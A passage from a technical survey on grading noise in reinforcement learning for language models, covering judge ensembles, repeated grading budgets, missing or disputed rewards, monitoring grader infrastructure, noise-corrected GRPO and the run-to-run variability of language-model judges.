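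Ensemble members may also make the same errors, so an ensemble may reduce error less than its size suggests. Coste and colleagues combined five models that were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of two language-model judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

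An ensemble can still correct a consistent error that would recur if one reward model graded the same answer repeatedly. If one model always overrates a certain kind of answer and another does not, taking the lowest score removes the error.

### Evidence from training

Few experiments compare these rules by the policy they produce. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) train agents to operate desktop and phone software. They ask a vision-language model several times whether the agent's screenshots show success, and reward the agent if most of the answers are yes or, under a stricter setting, if all of them are.

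Yang and colleagues chose this design because false passes hurt training more than false fails in their experiments. They suggest that the policy learns what to do from a positive reward but gets less specific guidance from a negative one. Another explanation comes from the equation for the advantage gap, which implies that false passes do more harm when a policy usually fails.

*EvoLM* (2026) compared the rules more directly and found no benefit from combining judges. It trains a model to write grading criteria, then trains a policy with them. It tested five ways of combining the scores of five small judges, including averaging and majority voting. The policies trained on combined scores achieved between 66.2% and 67.7%, while the policy trained with a single judge achieved 69.3%. The evaluation used the same judge model as the training, which may have favoured the single-judge policy. The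 other judges may also have been worse, in which case combining the scores would have diluted those of the better judge.

Gupta and Joshi, whose survey mostly leaves out learned preference models, list aggregating judges as untested in reinforcement learning. All of these experiments except *ZeroGUI* combined different models. The main argument for repeating a test suite in training is therefore still the arithmetic.

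### Correlated gradings and systematic errors

The earlier correction for gradings in one batch applies to all of these rules. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, *k* gradings are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.4, three gradings are worth 1.7 and ten are worth 2.2. No number of gradings can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 2.5.

Retrying immediately on the same machine often gives a result correlated with the first. Suppose a correct output fails 10% of the time. If the retry is independent, the output fails both gradings 1% of the time. If the correlation is 0.4, the retry fails 46% of the time when the first grading does, so the output fails both 4.6% of the time. Waiting a while and using another machine makes the second grading more informative.

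Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine leading language models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, on questions such as whether the second sentence followed from the first. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Majority voting was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

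Even when all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each one's error pattern, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite another method, which models the judges' shared errors and beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

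Adding a different model helps more than adding another prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product descriptions with 21 combinations of models and prompts, and estimated that the 21 combinations were worth 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were worth somewhat more, at 3.5 independent votes.

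None of these rules can remove a systematic error, because they all give full reward to an incorrect output with *q* = 1 and no reward to a correct output with *q* = 0. A second grader can catch the error only if it does not make the same one.

### Dividing a budget between gradings and rollouts

A team with a fixed budget can spend it on grading each output more often or on collecting more rollouts. Extra gradings reduce only the run-to-run variance, σ²within, while extra rollouts also average over the differences between outputs, σ²between. With *n* rollouts and the mean of *k* independent gradings of each, the variance of the average reward is

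(σ²between + σ²within/*k*) / *n*

Let a rollout cost *c*ᵣ and a grading cost *c*ᵍ. A budget *B* then pays for *n* = *B*/(*c*ᵣ + *k* · *c*ᵍ) rollouts. Substituting this for *n* gives

(σ²between + σ²within/*k*) · (*c*ᵣ + *k* · *c*ᵍ) / *B*

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on *k*. The term *k* · *c*ᵍ · σ²between grows with more gradings, and the term *c*ᵣ · σ²within/*k* shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

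*k* = √((*c*ᵣ/*c*ᵍ) · (σ²within/σ²between))

For the grader that errs one time in ten and a policy that is right half the time, the reward variance is 0.16 between outputs and 0.09 within them. If a rollout costs as much as 50 gradings, as it might for a long coding task with a quick test suite, the best *k* is 5.3. Grading each output five times then reaches a given precision at 23% lower cost than grading it once. Grading three times saves 21%, so the exact choice matters little. If a rollout costs only as much as two gradings, the best *k* is 1.06, and grading every output twice would raise the cost of that precision by 9%.

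Repeated grading saves little when the grader is fairly stable. In the earlier audit example, the run-to-run variance was 0.015 out of a total of 0.24. Even if each rollout uses as much of the budget as 50 gradings, the best *k* is 1.8, and a second grading saves about 1%. A team should therefore measure its run-to-run variance before adopting repeated grading.

Grading time can vary greatly with the choice of grader. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges in otherwise identical training runs. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its judgments spent 25 hours judging, while a lightweight classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model spent 2.3 hours. By the formula, a grader that is 10.7 times faster justifies 3.3 times as many gradings if it is equally noisy. But even without repeated gradings, the classifier produced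 the better policy, which scored 0.643 compared with 0.594, so replacing the grader can be more worthwhile than repeating its gradings.

Correlation between gradings lowers the best *k*, because repeated grading does not reduce the noise that the gradings share. The formula should count this shared noise in σ²between instead of σ²within. With a correlation of 0.4, the best *k* in the example with costly rollouts falls from 5.3 to 3.7.

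Errors can also recur across rollouts of the same task, in which case the formula makes extra rollouts look more useful than they are. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight rollouts, using four rule-based answer checkers, though some of that correlation may reflect task difficulty. At that level, averaging eight rollouts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones.

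On hard tasks the formula has the opposite bias. It counts only the reduction in variance, but an extra rollout, unlike an extra grading, may also find a solution that the policy rarely produces. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) searched for the best way to allocate a fixed amount of computation to rollouts and found that, as the amount grew, the best allocation used more rollouts per problem on both easy and hard sets. If the policy seldom succeeds, a team should grade less often than the formula suggests and repeat gradings only for the few outputs that pass.

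## Handling disputed rewards during a training run

Quarantine and repeated grading deal with instability that a team can anticipate. But during training, containers crash, services drop requests, and gradings that once matched start to differ. The team needs a way to detect rewards it cannot trust, and then has to decide what to do with them.

### Passes, fails and no verdict

A training system that records only passes and fails will usually count a crashed grading as a fail, and the update then discourages whatever the policy did. The system can instead record a third outcome, no verdict. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *iCoder-27B*, did this when training a model that writes hardware designs and GPU kernels. Their system retried any grading that hit one of a fixed list of infrastructure errors. If there was still no verdict, it recorded a reward of −1 as a marker and excluded the rollout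 from the update. Any error not on the list counted against the policy's output.

In one hardware benchmark, the test program tried to open a missing input file before it reached the model's design, so it failed regardless of the design. Other test programs stopped early without reporting anything, and the system counted them as passes because there was no failure message. Yang and colleagues then required an explicit pass before giving any reward.

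The difficult part is deciding which errors belong on the list. *Maco-RL* (2026) includes failed environment start-ups and service failures, but not timeouts, step limits or exhausted context, which it treats as part of the policy's attempt. *PyVision-RL* (2026) removes broken rollouts even when the agent's own code timed out or crashed, so the update never discourages that code. A long list also lets an incorrect output that crashes the grader avoid the negative advantage it should receive.

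Sometimes the grader grades work that a fault has already spoiled. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on a system for recovering interrupted rollouts, warns that an environment failure can change what a training sample means. If a container restarts without the agent's edits, the log still contains the agent's commands, but the files no longer match them. A grader would correctly fail the final state, but the policy did not cause it, so the sample should also receive no verdict.

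### What each treatment does to the group

If the system has saved the output, it should first grade that output again, preferably on another machine. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs coding agents in training. The trainer retries recognised infrastructure failures and samples a new rollout if the retries produce no verdict. Resampling keeps the group full but favours short attempts, because faults interrupt long ones more often.

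When no verdict can be obtained for a rollout, how the missing reward is handled affects every other rollout in the group. The table compares two groups of eight rollouts, one with four passes, three fails and one missing verdict, and the other with seven passes and one missing verdict.

| Treatment of the missing verdict | First group: mean, standard deviation | First group: advantage of a pass, a fail | Second group: advantage of a pass |
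|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a fail | 0.50, 0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.38 |
| Count it as a fail, then mask the rollout | 0.50, 0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.38 |
| Mask the rollout before calculating | 0.57, 0.49 | +0.87, −1.15 | 0 |
| Replace it with the mean of the others | 0.57, 0.46 | +0.93, −1.23 | 0 |
| Drop the group | none | 0, 0 | 0 |

Counting the missing verdict as a fail gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65 in the second group. Masking the rollout afterwards removes this penalty but leaves the false fail in the group's mean and standard deviation, so the update still reinforces the other seven rollouts for scoring above it. *Explore More, Drift Less* therefore removes faulty rollouts before calculating advantages. Maco-RL likewise excludes them from both the group's baseline and the gradient.

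Yang and colleagues do the same, calculating the usual advantage from the judged rollouts alone and setting it to zero for the rest. They also divide the loss by the number of judged rollouts. A group with fewer than two judged rollouts has no effect.

They reject replacing missing verdicts with the mean because this shrinks the standard deviation and so inflates the other advantages. The inflation is small, at 7% when one verdict in eight is missing and 15% when two are. Replacement is convenient because it keeps the group the same size, which some training software requires.

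*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) duplicates valid rollouts to restore the group size if more than half of the group's rollouts are valid, and otherwise discards the group. Duplication adds no information and counts the duplicated rollouts twice, but discarding every affected group would be far more wasteful. If 5% of rollouts independently lack a verdict, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one such rollout.

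Some teams resolve disputed rewards against the policy. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language-model judge reviews rollouts that have passed automated checks and can overrule the pass. Under one setting, a rollout fails if the judge still does not respond after retries. This prevents unreviewed passes from earning a reward, but a faulty judge service will produce false fails, all of them among rollouts that passed the automated checks. The setting makes sense if the team worries more about exploits than about lost successes.

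### Dual-Noise Verification

A reward can also be suspect because two gradings disagree. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, handle such disputes while training policies that control robots. The policies train inside a world model, which generates video predicting the results of the robot's actions. A vision-language model judges from each video whether the robot succeeded. The video can falsely show success, for example when an object appears where the robot never put it.

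Their check, Dual-Noise Verification, works as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task in the world model, and the judge labels each video a success or a failure.
2. For each success, the world model replays the same actions with fresh random noise, and the judge labels the new video.
3. If the second label is a failure, the system marks the reward as disputed.
4. It replaces each disputed reward with the mean of the trusted rewards. This leaves the group's mean unchanged, so the disputed rollout is exactly average and its advantage is zero.
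5. If more than two rewards in the group are disputed, it discards the whole group.

The actions stay fixed in the replay, but the video and the judge's answer can both vary, so either may cause a dispute. The check also tests only for false passes. If an incorrect output has a pass probability of *q* = 0.1, its false-pass rate falls from 10% to 1%. A correct output with *q* = 0.9 still falsely fails 10% of the time, and another 9% of the time it passes and then loses its reward in the replay.

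Wang and colleagues trained policies with and without the check and tested them on four sets of simulated tasks. The check raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3% with a world model trained without data from the target tasks, and from 54.5% to 57.1% with one trained on ten demonstrations per set. It improved the result in all eight comparisons. The largest gains, of 5.0 and 5.8 points, were on long tasks, where errors in the generated video accumulate. The check made the world-model stage take about 1.3 times as long.

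The evidence is encouraging but limited. With 500 test episodes per set, each average gain has a standard error of about 1.5 points from test sampling, not counting variation between training runs. The researchers also report that the check speeds up early training, but with the first world model it made almost no difference on three sets after ten updates and lowered success on the fourth by 4.2 points. By 20 updates, three sets had improved. The ablation compares the full procedure only with no check, so it does not show that replacing a disputed reward works better than masking it or counting it as a fail.

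The check cannot correct for a judge that misses most successes, because the procedure does not recheck anything judged a failure. On one of the four sets, the judge recognised only about a quarter of the true successes in a separate test.

### What double grading gains and loses

A team whose grader runs tests could grade every output twice and mask those on which the two gradings disagree. If a correct output passes each grading with probability *q* = 0.9, the gradings disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Both pass it 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so 0.81/0.82 = 98.8% of the agreed verdicts are right, compared with 90% for a single grading.

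But masking discards 18% of these rollouts. The earlier rule of grading until one verdict leads by two is also right 98.8% of the time and discards nothing, though it needs 2.4 gradings on average instead of 2. Since a rollout usually takes far more compute than a grading, more gradings are normally the better choice. Masking is more useful when further gradings would be slow or would probably repeat the same error.

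Masking also affects some solutions much more than others. An output with *q* = 0.5 is disputed half the time, and its agreed verdicts are split evenly between passes and fails. The 8-second program from the earlier timeout example has *q* = 0.77 under normal load. It passes both gradings 60% of the time and fails both 5% of the time. In the other 35%, the gradings disagree and its reward is masked. The 2-second program almost always passes both.

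On a hard task, this increases the accidental preference for speed. Suppose the slow program is the only correct output in a group of eight and the others always fail. It gets an advantage of +2.65 whenever it passes, which happens 77% of the time with one grading but only 60% with two. On the busy cluster, the figures are 50% and 25%. A fast solution would get that advantage almost every time.

On an easy task, masking has the opposite effect. If the other seven outputs are fast and correct, the update wrongly discourages the slow program 23% of the time with one grading and 5% with two. The same arithmetic applies to an unusual solution that depends on an unreliable library or service.

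Dropping whole groups removes more data from unstable tasks than from stable ones. The rule in Dual-Noise Verification discards 3% of groups if all eight outputs have *q* = 0.9, and 32% if they all have *q* = 0.5.

Published accounts give little detail on what masks remove in practice. *Explore More, Drift Less* reports that similar runs levelled off at a score of about 47 before the team stabilised its servers and introduced the fault rule, and at 73–74 afterwards. This comparison cannot separate the effect of fewer false fails from that of fewer lost rollouts. The team did not log how many rollouts it excluded or retrain with those rollouts scored as failures, which would have shown how much the exclusions mattered.

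### Control outputs and live regrading

A control output is one whose correct verdict the team already knows. If the team regrades control outputs on a schedule, through the same queue as the training rollouts, a wrong verdict points to a fault in the grader or its machines. The controls need to include both correct and incorrect outputs, because a grader that passes everything would seem to work if tested only on correct ones.

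Yan and colleagues run a similar check before training. The reference patch must pass twice and an empty patch must fail twice, which takes 0.06 to 0.14 container-hours per task. The check rejected two Django tasks whose tests accepted an empty patch. An earlier production campaign had included both tasks, and stricter tests showed that roughly a fifth of the passes on them were wrong. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) checked 14,601 environments before training and marked 6.9% invalid, mostly because they failed a test of their own starting state. Repeating such checks during a run would also catch environments that break later.

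Some controls should run close to the resource limits so that a drop in their pass rate can reveal overload. The 8-second program's pass rate falls from 93% on the quiet cluster to 50% on the busy one, while a 2-second program passes on both.

The system can also check the grading conditions directly. In Sandman, the container compares its network access, processor and memory limits, time limit, hash seed and time zone with the declared settings before each grading. Changes in such conditions changed the verdicts on 15 of 500 reference patches from SWE-bench Verified, 11 of them because the container could not reach the network.

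Controls cannot reveal a fault that only the policy's own outputs trigger, so a team also needs the small double-graded sample of live rollouts described earlier. Yan and colleagues collected one while testing whether they could reuse grading containers. The two gradings agreed in all 2,103 cases where both used fresh containers, and in 3,642 of the 3,646 cases where at least one container was reused. Three of the four disagreements came from one container whose testing tool had an unexplained fault, and the fourth from a flaky test. Their system now retires a container after eight uses, or sooner if its verdict contradicts an earlier one.

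### Alarms by task, host and time

An overall disagreement rate of 0.1% would not have exposed that faulty container, so the team should count disagreements, missing verdicts and failed controls by task, by machine and by hour. Problems clustered on one task suggest a bad test, problems on one machine suggest a bad host, and problems within one hour suggest an outage.

The alarm threshold has to allow for the number of machines being monitored. If 0.5% of gradings normally lack a verdict, a machine that performs 400 gradings a day will average two missing verdicts a day. It will have eight or more by chance on about one day in 900. With 100 machines, an alarm set at eight would go off falsely about once every nine days, and one set at five would do so about five times a day.

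Comparing the masked rollouts with the remaining ones also helps. If the masked ones are longer or use more memory, the mask is changing what the policy learns.

When an alarm goes off, the team can regrade recent outputs that have not yet been used in an update. Undoing updates that used bad rewards requires returning to an earlier checkpoint. Yang and colleagues' procedure stops training if too many rollouts lack a verdict. Good records also help with diagnosis. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes frequent training crashes. The developers discovered only after closer monitoring that many came from the environment, not the learning algorithm.

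These monitoring practices rest mostly on engineering judgement. Yan and colleagues ran one of the few controlled comparisons, with six pairs of training runs. One run in each pair added the checks on reference and empty patches, reused grading containers and restricted access to them. These runs scored 2.3 percentage points lower on held-out tasks (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.2 points). The changes also removed three tasks from training and made about half of the gradings wait for a new container, so the result does not show that the checks were harmful.

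## Correcting the update for a known error rate

A training team that knows how often its grader makes mistakes can grade each output once and adjust the learning signal to compensate. This takes less work than regrading everything, but it corrects only the average effect of the mistakes, so a correct output that the grader marks wrong still counts as a failure.

### The backward correction

Write *f* for the false-pass rate and *m* for the false-fail rate, so that *J* = 1 − *f* − *m*. Correct outputs then earn an average reward of *f* + *J*, and incorrect ones earn *f*. Subtracting *f* and dividing by *J* turns these averages back into 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction:

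corrected reward = (*R* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

The idea comes from supervised learning, where Natarajan and others used it in 2013 to train classifiers on mislabelled data.

Suppose the grader makes 5% false passes and 20% false fails, so *J* is 0.75. A pass becomes 0.95/0.75 = 1.267 and a fail becomes −0.05/0.75 = −0.067. The averages are then

correct output: 0.80 × 1.267 + 0.20 × (−0.067) = 1

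incorrect output: 0.05 × 1.267 + 0.95 × (−0.067) = 0

The correction also multiplies the variance of the grading noise by 1/*J*², which in this example raises the variance for a correct output from 0.16 to 0.28. This factor grows without bound as *J* approaches zero. The table assumes equal rates of false passes and false fails.

| Each error rate | *J* | A pass becomes | A fail becomes | Standard deviation for one output |
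|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.4 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 5.0 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 25 |

The real difference between a correct and an incorrect output is 1 in every row. Dividing by *J* scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the correction does not reduce the number of extra rollouts needed.

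If the training method subtracts the group's average reward, *f* cancels out and the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. When *J* is the same for all tasks, this acts like a higher learning rate for the reward. Its main benefit is to restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, since noise weakens only the reward. Without the correction, the penalty is in effect a third too strong at *J* = 0.75.

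### Why the correction cancels in GRPO

Standard GRPO removes the correction completely, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every reward in a group changes from *R* to *aR* + *b*, where *a* is positive. The mean becomes *a* · mean(*R*) + *b* and the standard deviation becomes *a* · std(*R*). The advantage is then

(*aR* + *b* − *a* · mean(*R*) − *b*) / (*a* · std(*R*)) = (*R* − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

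which is the advantage without any correction. In a group with four passes and four fails, the corrected rewards of 1.267 and −0.067 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.667. The advantages are +1 and −1, as before. Any other estimate of the error rates with a positive *J* would give the same result, apart from a tiny effect of the constant that guards against division by zero.

Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by a number that is fixed or changes slowly during training, rather than by the current group's standard deviation. Before dividing, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group.

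### The forward correction

The forward correction needs only the false-fail rate, *m*, and avoids dividing by *J*. It replaces the advantage with a weight of *m* for a pass and *m* − 1 for a fail. With 20% false fails, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct output has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. An incorrect output with a 5% false-pass rate has an average weight of 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75, which is −*J*. On average, the update discourages incorrect outputs and so shifts probability towards correct ones. The false-pass rate affects the size of the update but not its direction.

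However, the uncorrected reward already moves the policy in the right direction on average. Both forward weights equal the raw reward minus the constant 1 − *m*, and subtracting a constant does not change a plain policy gradient on average. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in practice, because batches are finite and GRPO adds a KL penalty and clipping (a limit on how far one update can move the policy).

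The forward correction also differs from GRPO when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. If all eight rollouts fail, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, whereas the forward correction gives each a weight of −0.8, so a task that the policy never solves keeps affecting the update.

#### Estimating the false-fail rate during training

Cai and colleagues estimate *m* while the policy trains. Their main grader is a rule-based checker that compares the final answer with the known one. At each step they send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, the small language model described earlier, and count how many it accepts. They scale this count up to all the rejected answers and treat every answer the checker accepted as correct.

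Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. TinyV rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and accepts 10. At that rate, about 100 of the 600 rejections are false fails, which is 20% of the roughly 500 correct answers. A moving average smooths this estimate and lets it follow changes in the policy.

TinyV's own mistakes bias the estimate upwards. If it also wrongly accepted 5% of the 50 incorrect answers in the sample, the estimated rate would rise to about 24%.

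#### Results on mathematics problems

The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. When they added artificial noise of 10% false passes and 20% false fails, both corrections nearly matched the results of training without noise. The next table shows average first-attempt accuracy on six benchmarks when the noise came from the real checker.

| Model | Before training | Checker alone | Checker with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
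|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Using TinyV only to overturn rejections lowered the average for three of the four models, which is surprising because it should have made the rewards more accurate.

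These gains may not come from knowing the error rate. The forward correction also stops subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and the comparison does not separate these changes. In another test, the researchers gave the forward correction false-fail rates from 10% to 30% when the true rate was 20%, and accuracy hardly changed. A rough estimate is therefore enough, but this also suggests that the exact rate contributed little. The backward correction was more sensitive, and its accuracy fell when the researchers overestimated the error rates.

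### Noise-corrected GRPO

In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (ICML 2026), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) use the same backward correction but estimate both error rates before training. They set aside 20% of the dataset and corrupt half of its correct answers by changing numbers in mathematics solutions or adding bugs to code. They then count how often the grader passes corrupted answers and fails intact ones. For GSM8K, this gives 747 corrupted and 747 intact answers.

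The graders were reward models, with scores converted to pass or fail. The policies were trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would cancel the correction.

| Grader and dataset | False passes | False fails | Policy | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
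| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, APPS (code) | 53% | 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, APPS (code) | 53% | 23.3% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The correction also helped in all 16 Dr. GRPO comparisons with artificial noise in the main experiments. With 30% false passes and 40% false fails, Qwen3-0.6B reached 62.2% on GSM8K without the correction and 68.3% with it, compared with 74.3% after training without the noise.

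The consistent gains are encouraging, but their cause is unclear. With one pair of rates for the whole dataset, the correction only divides every advantage by *J*. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, so the correction should mainly weaken the KL penalty relative to the advantages. They did not compare the correction with simply lowering that penalty. In one setting, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% from clean training. They suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, but there is no reason to expect that from a method that only restores the clean update.

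Standard clipping, which the main experiments omitted, improved scores almost as much as the correction in a shorter test. With 10% false passes and 20% false fails, the Llama model scored 51.3% with neither method, 57.0% with clipping alone, 58.0% with the correction alone and 61.0% with both.

#### Replacing the standard deviation

For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with a perfect grader. They take the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtract the part due to grading noise:

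*Z* = Var(corrected rewards) − [*r̄* · *m*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r̄*) · *f*(1 − *f*)] / *J*²

where *r̄* is the group's mean corrected reward. They then divide by √*Z* instead of the group's standard deviation. With 5% false passes, 20% false fails and four passes in a group of eight, the advantages become ±1.21, about 29% larger than without the correction.

In small groups, *Z* can be negative. With seven passes in eight, *Z* is −0.08 and *r̄* is 1.1, which would mean 110% of the outputs were correct. The method then replaces *Z* with a small positive number. If that number is 0.01, the failing rollout gets an advantage of −11.7, compared with −2.5 in ordinary GRPO with the same sample variance formula. On a task that the policy always solves, 34% of groups would contain exactly one false fail, so the correction can magnify the worst updates on easy tasks. The experiments used groups of five,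 in which four passes give a negative *Z* at the Llama reward model's error rates.

In two runs on GSM8K with real reward models, the full method improved Qwen3-0.6B from 76.5% to 79.1% and from 72.4% to 75.2%. The researchers also tested the backward correction while still dividing by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By the cancellation argument, this should match uncorrected training, but the scores differed by −3.7 and +0.8 points. Each setting used one fixed seed, so variation between training runs is a more likely explanation than the researchers' interpretation that the correction needs both parts. That variation would be as large as the full method's gains.

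#### How accurate the rates need to be

Estimating *J* takes more graded answers as the grader gets worse. El Mansouri and colleagues derive a sample size that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an estimate within 10% of the true value. It is about 1,400 correct and 1,400 incorrect answers at *J* = 0.8, but about 88,000 of each at *J* = 0.1. The bound is conservative, so fewer would often be enough.

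Testing the grader on more answers does not help if those answers are unlike the policy's outputs. The grader may catch a changed number in a tidy reference solution but miss the mistakes the policy actually makes, and the estimated false-pass rate will then be too low. A team could instead have people or a more reliable grader check a sample of the policy's outputs, and repeat the check as the policy changes.

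### Filtering by agreement between gradients

Another approach drops rollouts that conflict with the rest of the batch, and needs no estimate of the error rates. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called Dynamic Trajectory Valuation. For each rollout, it computes the gradient, which is the change in parameters that the rollout would cause alone, and takes the dot product with the batch's average gradient. The dot product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, and the method drops those rollouts before updating the policy. It assumes that most rollouts in the batch point in a useful direction.

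The average includes each rollout's own gradient, which partly protects rollouts with large gradients from removal. Grading errors can produce such gradients. In the earlier example of one false fail among eight correct outputs, the misgraded rollout's advantage is seven times as large as the others'. If the outputs are otherwise similar, its gradient contributes 49 times as much to its own comparison with the average as the others' do to theirs. A leave-one-out version removes this protection by comparing each rollout only with the others.

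Jia and colleagues tested both versions by training Gemma-3-1B-IT on GSM8K with GRPO, using five seeds. In the corrupted setting, they reversed the reward ranking in 20% of groups.

| Method | Accuracy, clean rewards | Accuracy, 20% of groups reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| GRPO | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Dynamic Trajectory Valuation | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Leave-one-out version | 54.2% | 52.3% |

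The filter helped about as much with clean rewards as with corrupted ones, so the experiment is not evidence that it detects grading errors. It also could not detect these particular errors, because for GRPO it compares rollouts within one group. If a reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, it also reverses every gradient, and the dot products between gradients stay the same. The filter would then keep the same rollouts as it would without the reversal and update the policy in the wrong direction. This holds exactly for pass-or-fail rewards and approximately for finer scores.

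The researchers did not test the method on independent errors in single GRPO rollouts, which it has a better chance of finding. Results on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics benchmark, were mixed. With one training run each, first-attempt accuracy was 10.6% for GRPO, 9.2% for the standard filter and 13.3% for the leave-one-out version.

### When error rates differ between outputs

The backward and forward corrections usually use one set of error rates for many outputs, but real flake rates differ between tasks. Suppose half the tasks are stable, with a perfect grader, and the other half are unstable, with a grader that fails 40% of correct outputs but never passes an incorrect one. If both halves contain equally many correct outputs, the overall false-fail rate is 20%, so the correction divides rewards by 0.8. Correct outputs then earn an average of 1.25 on the stable tasks and 0.75 on the unstable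 ones. The unstable tasks still have 60% as much influence as the stable ones, the same as without the correction.

Separate rates for each task would remove this imbalance, but estimating them would take many gradings. The bound from El Mansouri and colleagues implies about 2,400 correct and 2,400 incorrect gradings for a task with *J* = 0.6. A team could share estimates between similar tasks, but differences within each group would remain. El Mansouri and colleagues leave rates that vary by task or difficulty to future work.

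Error rates also differ between outputs on the same task. The backward correction gives every pass the same value, so the slow program in the earlier timeout example still earns less on average than the fast one. An incorrect output that always passes would get the same corrected reward as a correct output that passes, which is 1.267 with the rates in the first example.

Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on errors that depended on the answer's format. The false-pass rate was 20% for every format, while the false-fail rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training, but 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

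This is the best evidence that the corrections can work when their assumptions fail, but the reason is unclear. Both formats had a positive *J*, so the simple theory predicts that uncorrected training should have improved the model. The corrected runs also changed how GRPO calculates advantages, which may explain part of the gap. Cai and colleagues show theoretically that the correction leaves some bias when errors depend on an output's features. The size of this bias depends on how strongly the errors are correlated with the direction of the update.

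## How much language-model judges vary on the same response

A language-model judge can give the same response different scores because it samples its words at random, because the server's arithmetic varies with its load, or because the provider has changed the model. In published tests, the share of verdicts that change when the judge is rerun ranges from about one in a thousand to more than one in ten, depending on the judge, its settings and how close the call is.

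### How a judge produces a score

A judge receives a prompt with the task, the response and the grading criteria. It usually writes an explanation first and then a verdict, such as a pass, a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two responses. It writes one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, and it picks token *i* with probability

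exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), summed over every token *j*

where *z* is the logit and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the judge has reached its verdict, and the logit for "pass" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "fail". If no other token is likely, the judge passes the response 62% of the time at *T* = 1 and 73% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest logit.

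A judge's verdict often varies more because its explanation changes between runs than because of randomness in sampling the verdict token. In the earlier example of a flawed proof, each check had a 30% chance of spotting the flaw, so the proof had a pass probability of 0.7. The final token's probability in a single run would not reveal this, because it may be close to 1 once the judge has written its explanation.

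Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its high default of 1.0. On items near the pass/fail boundary, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same score

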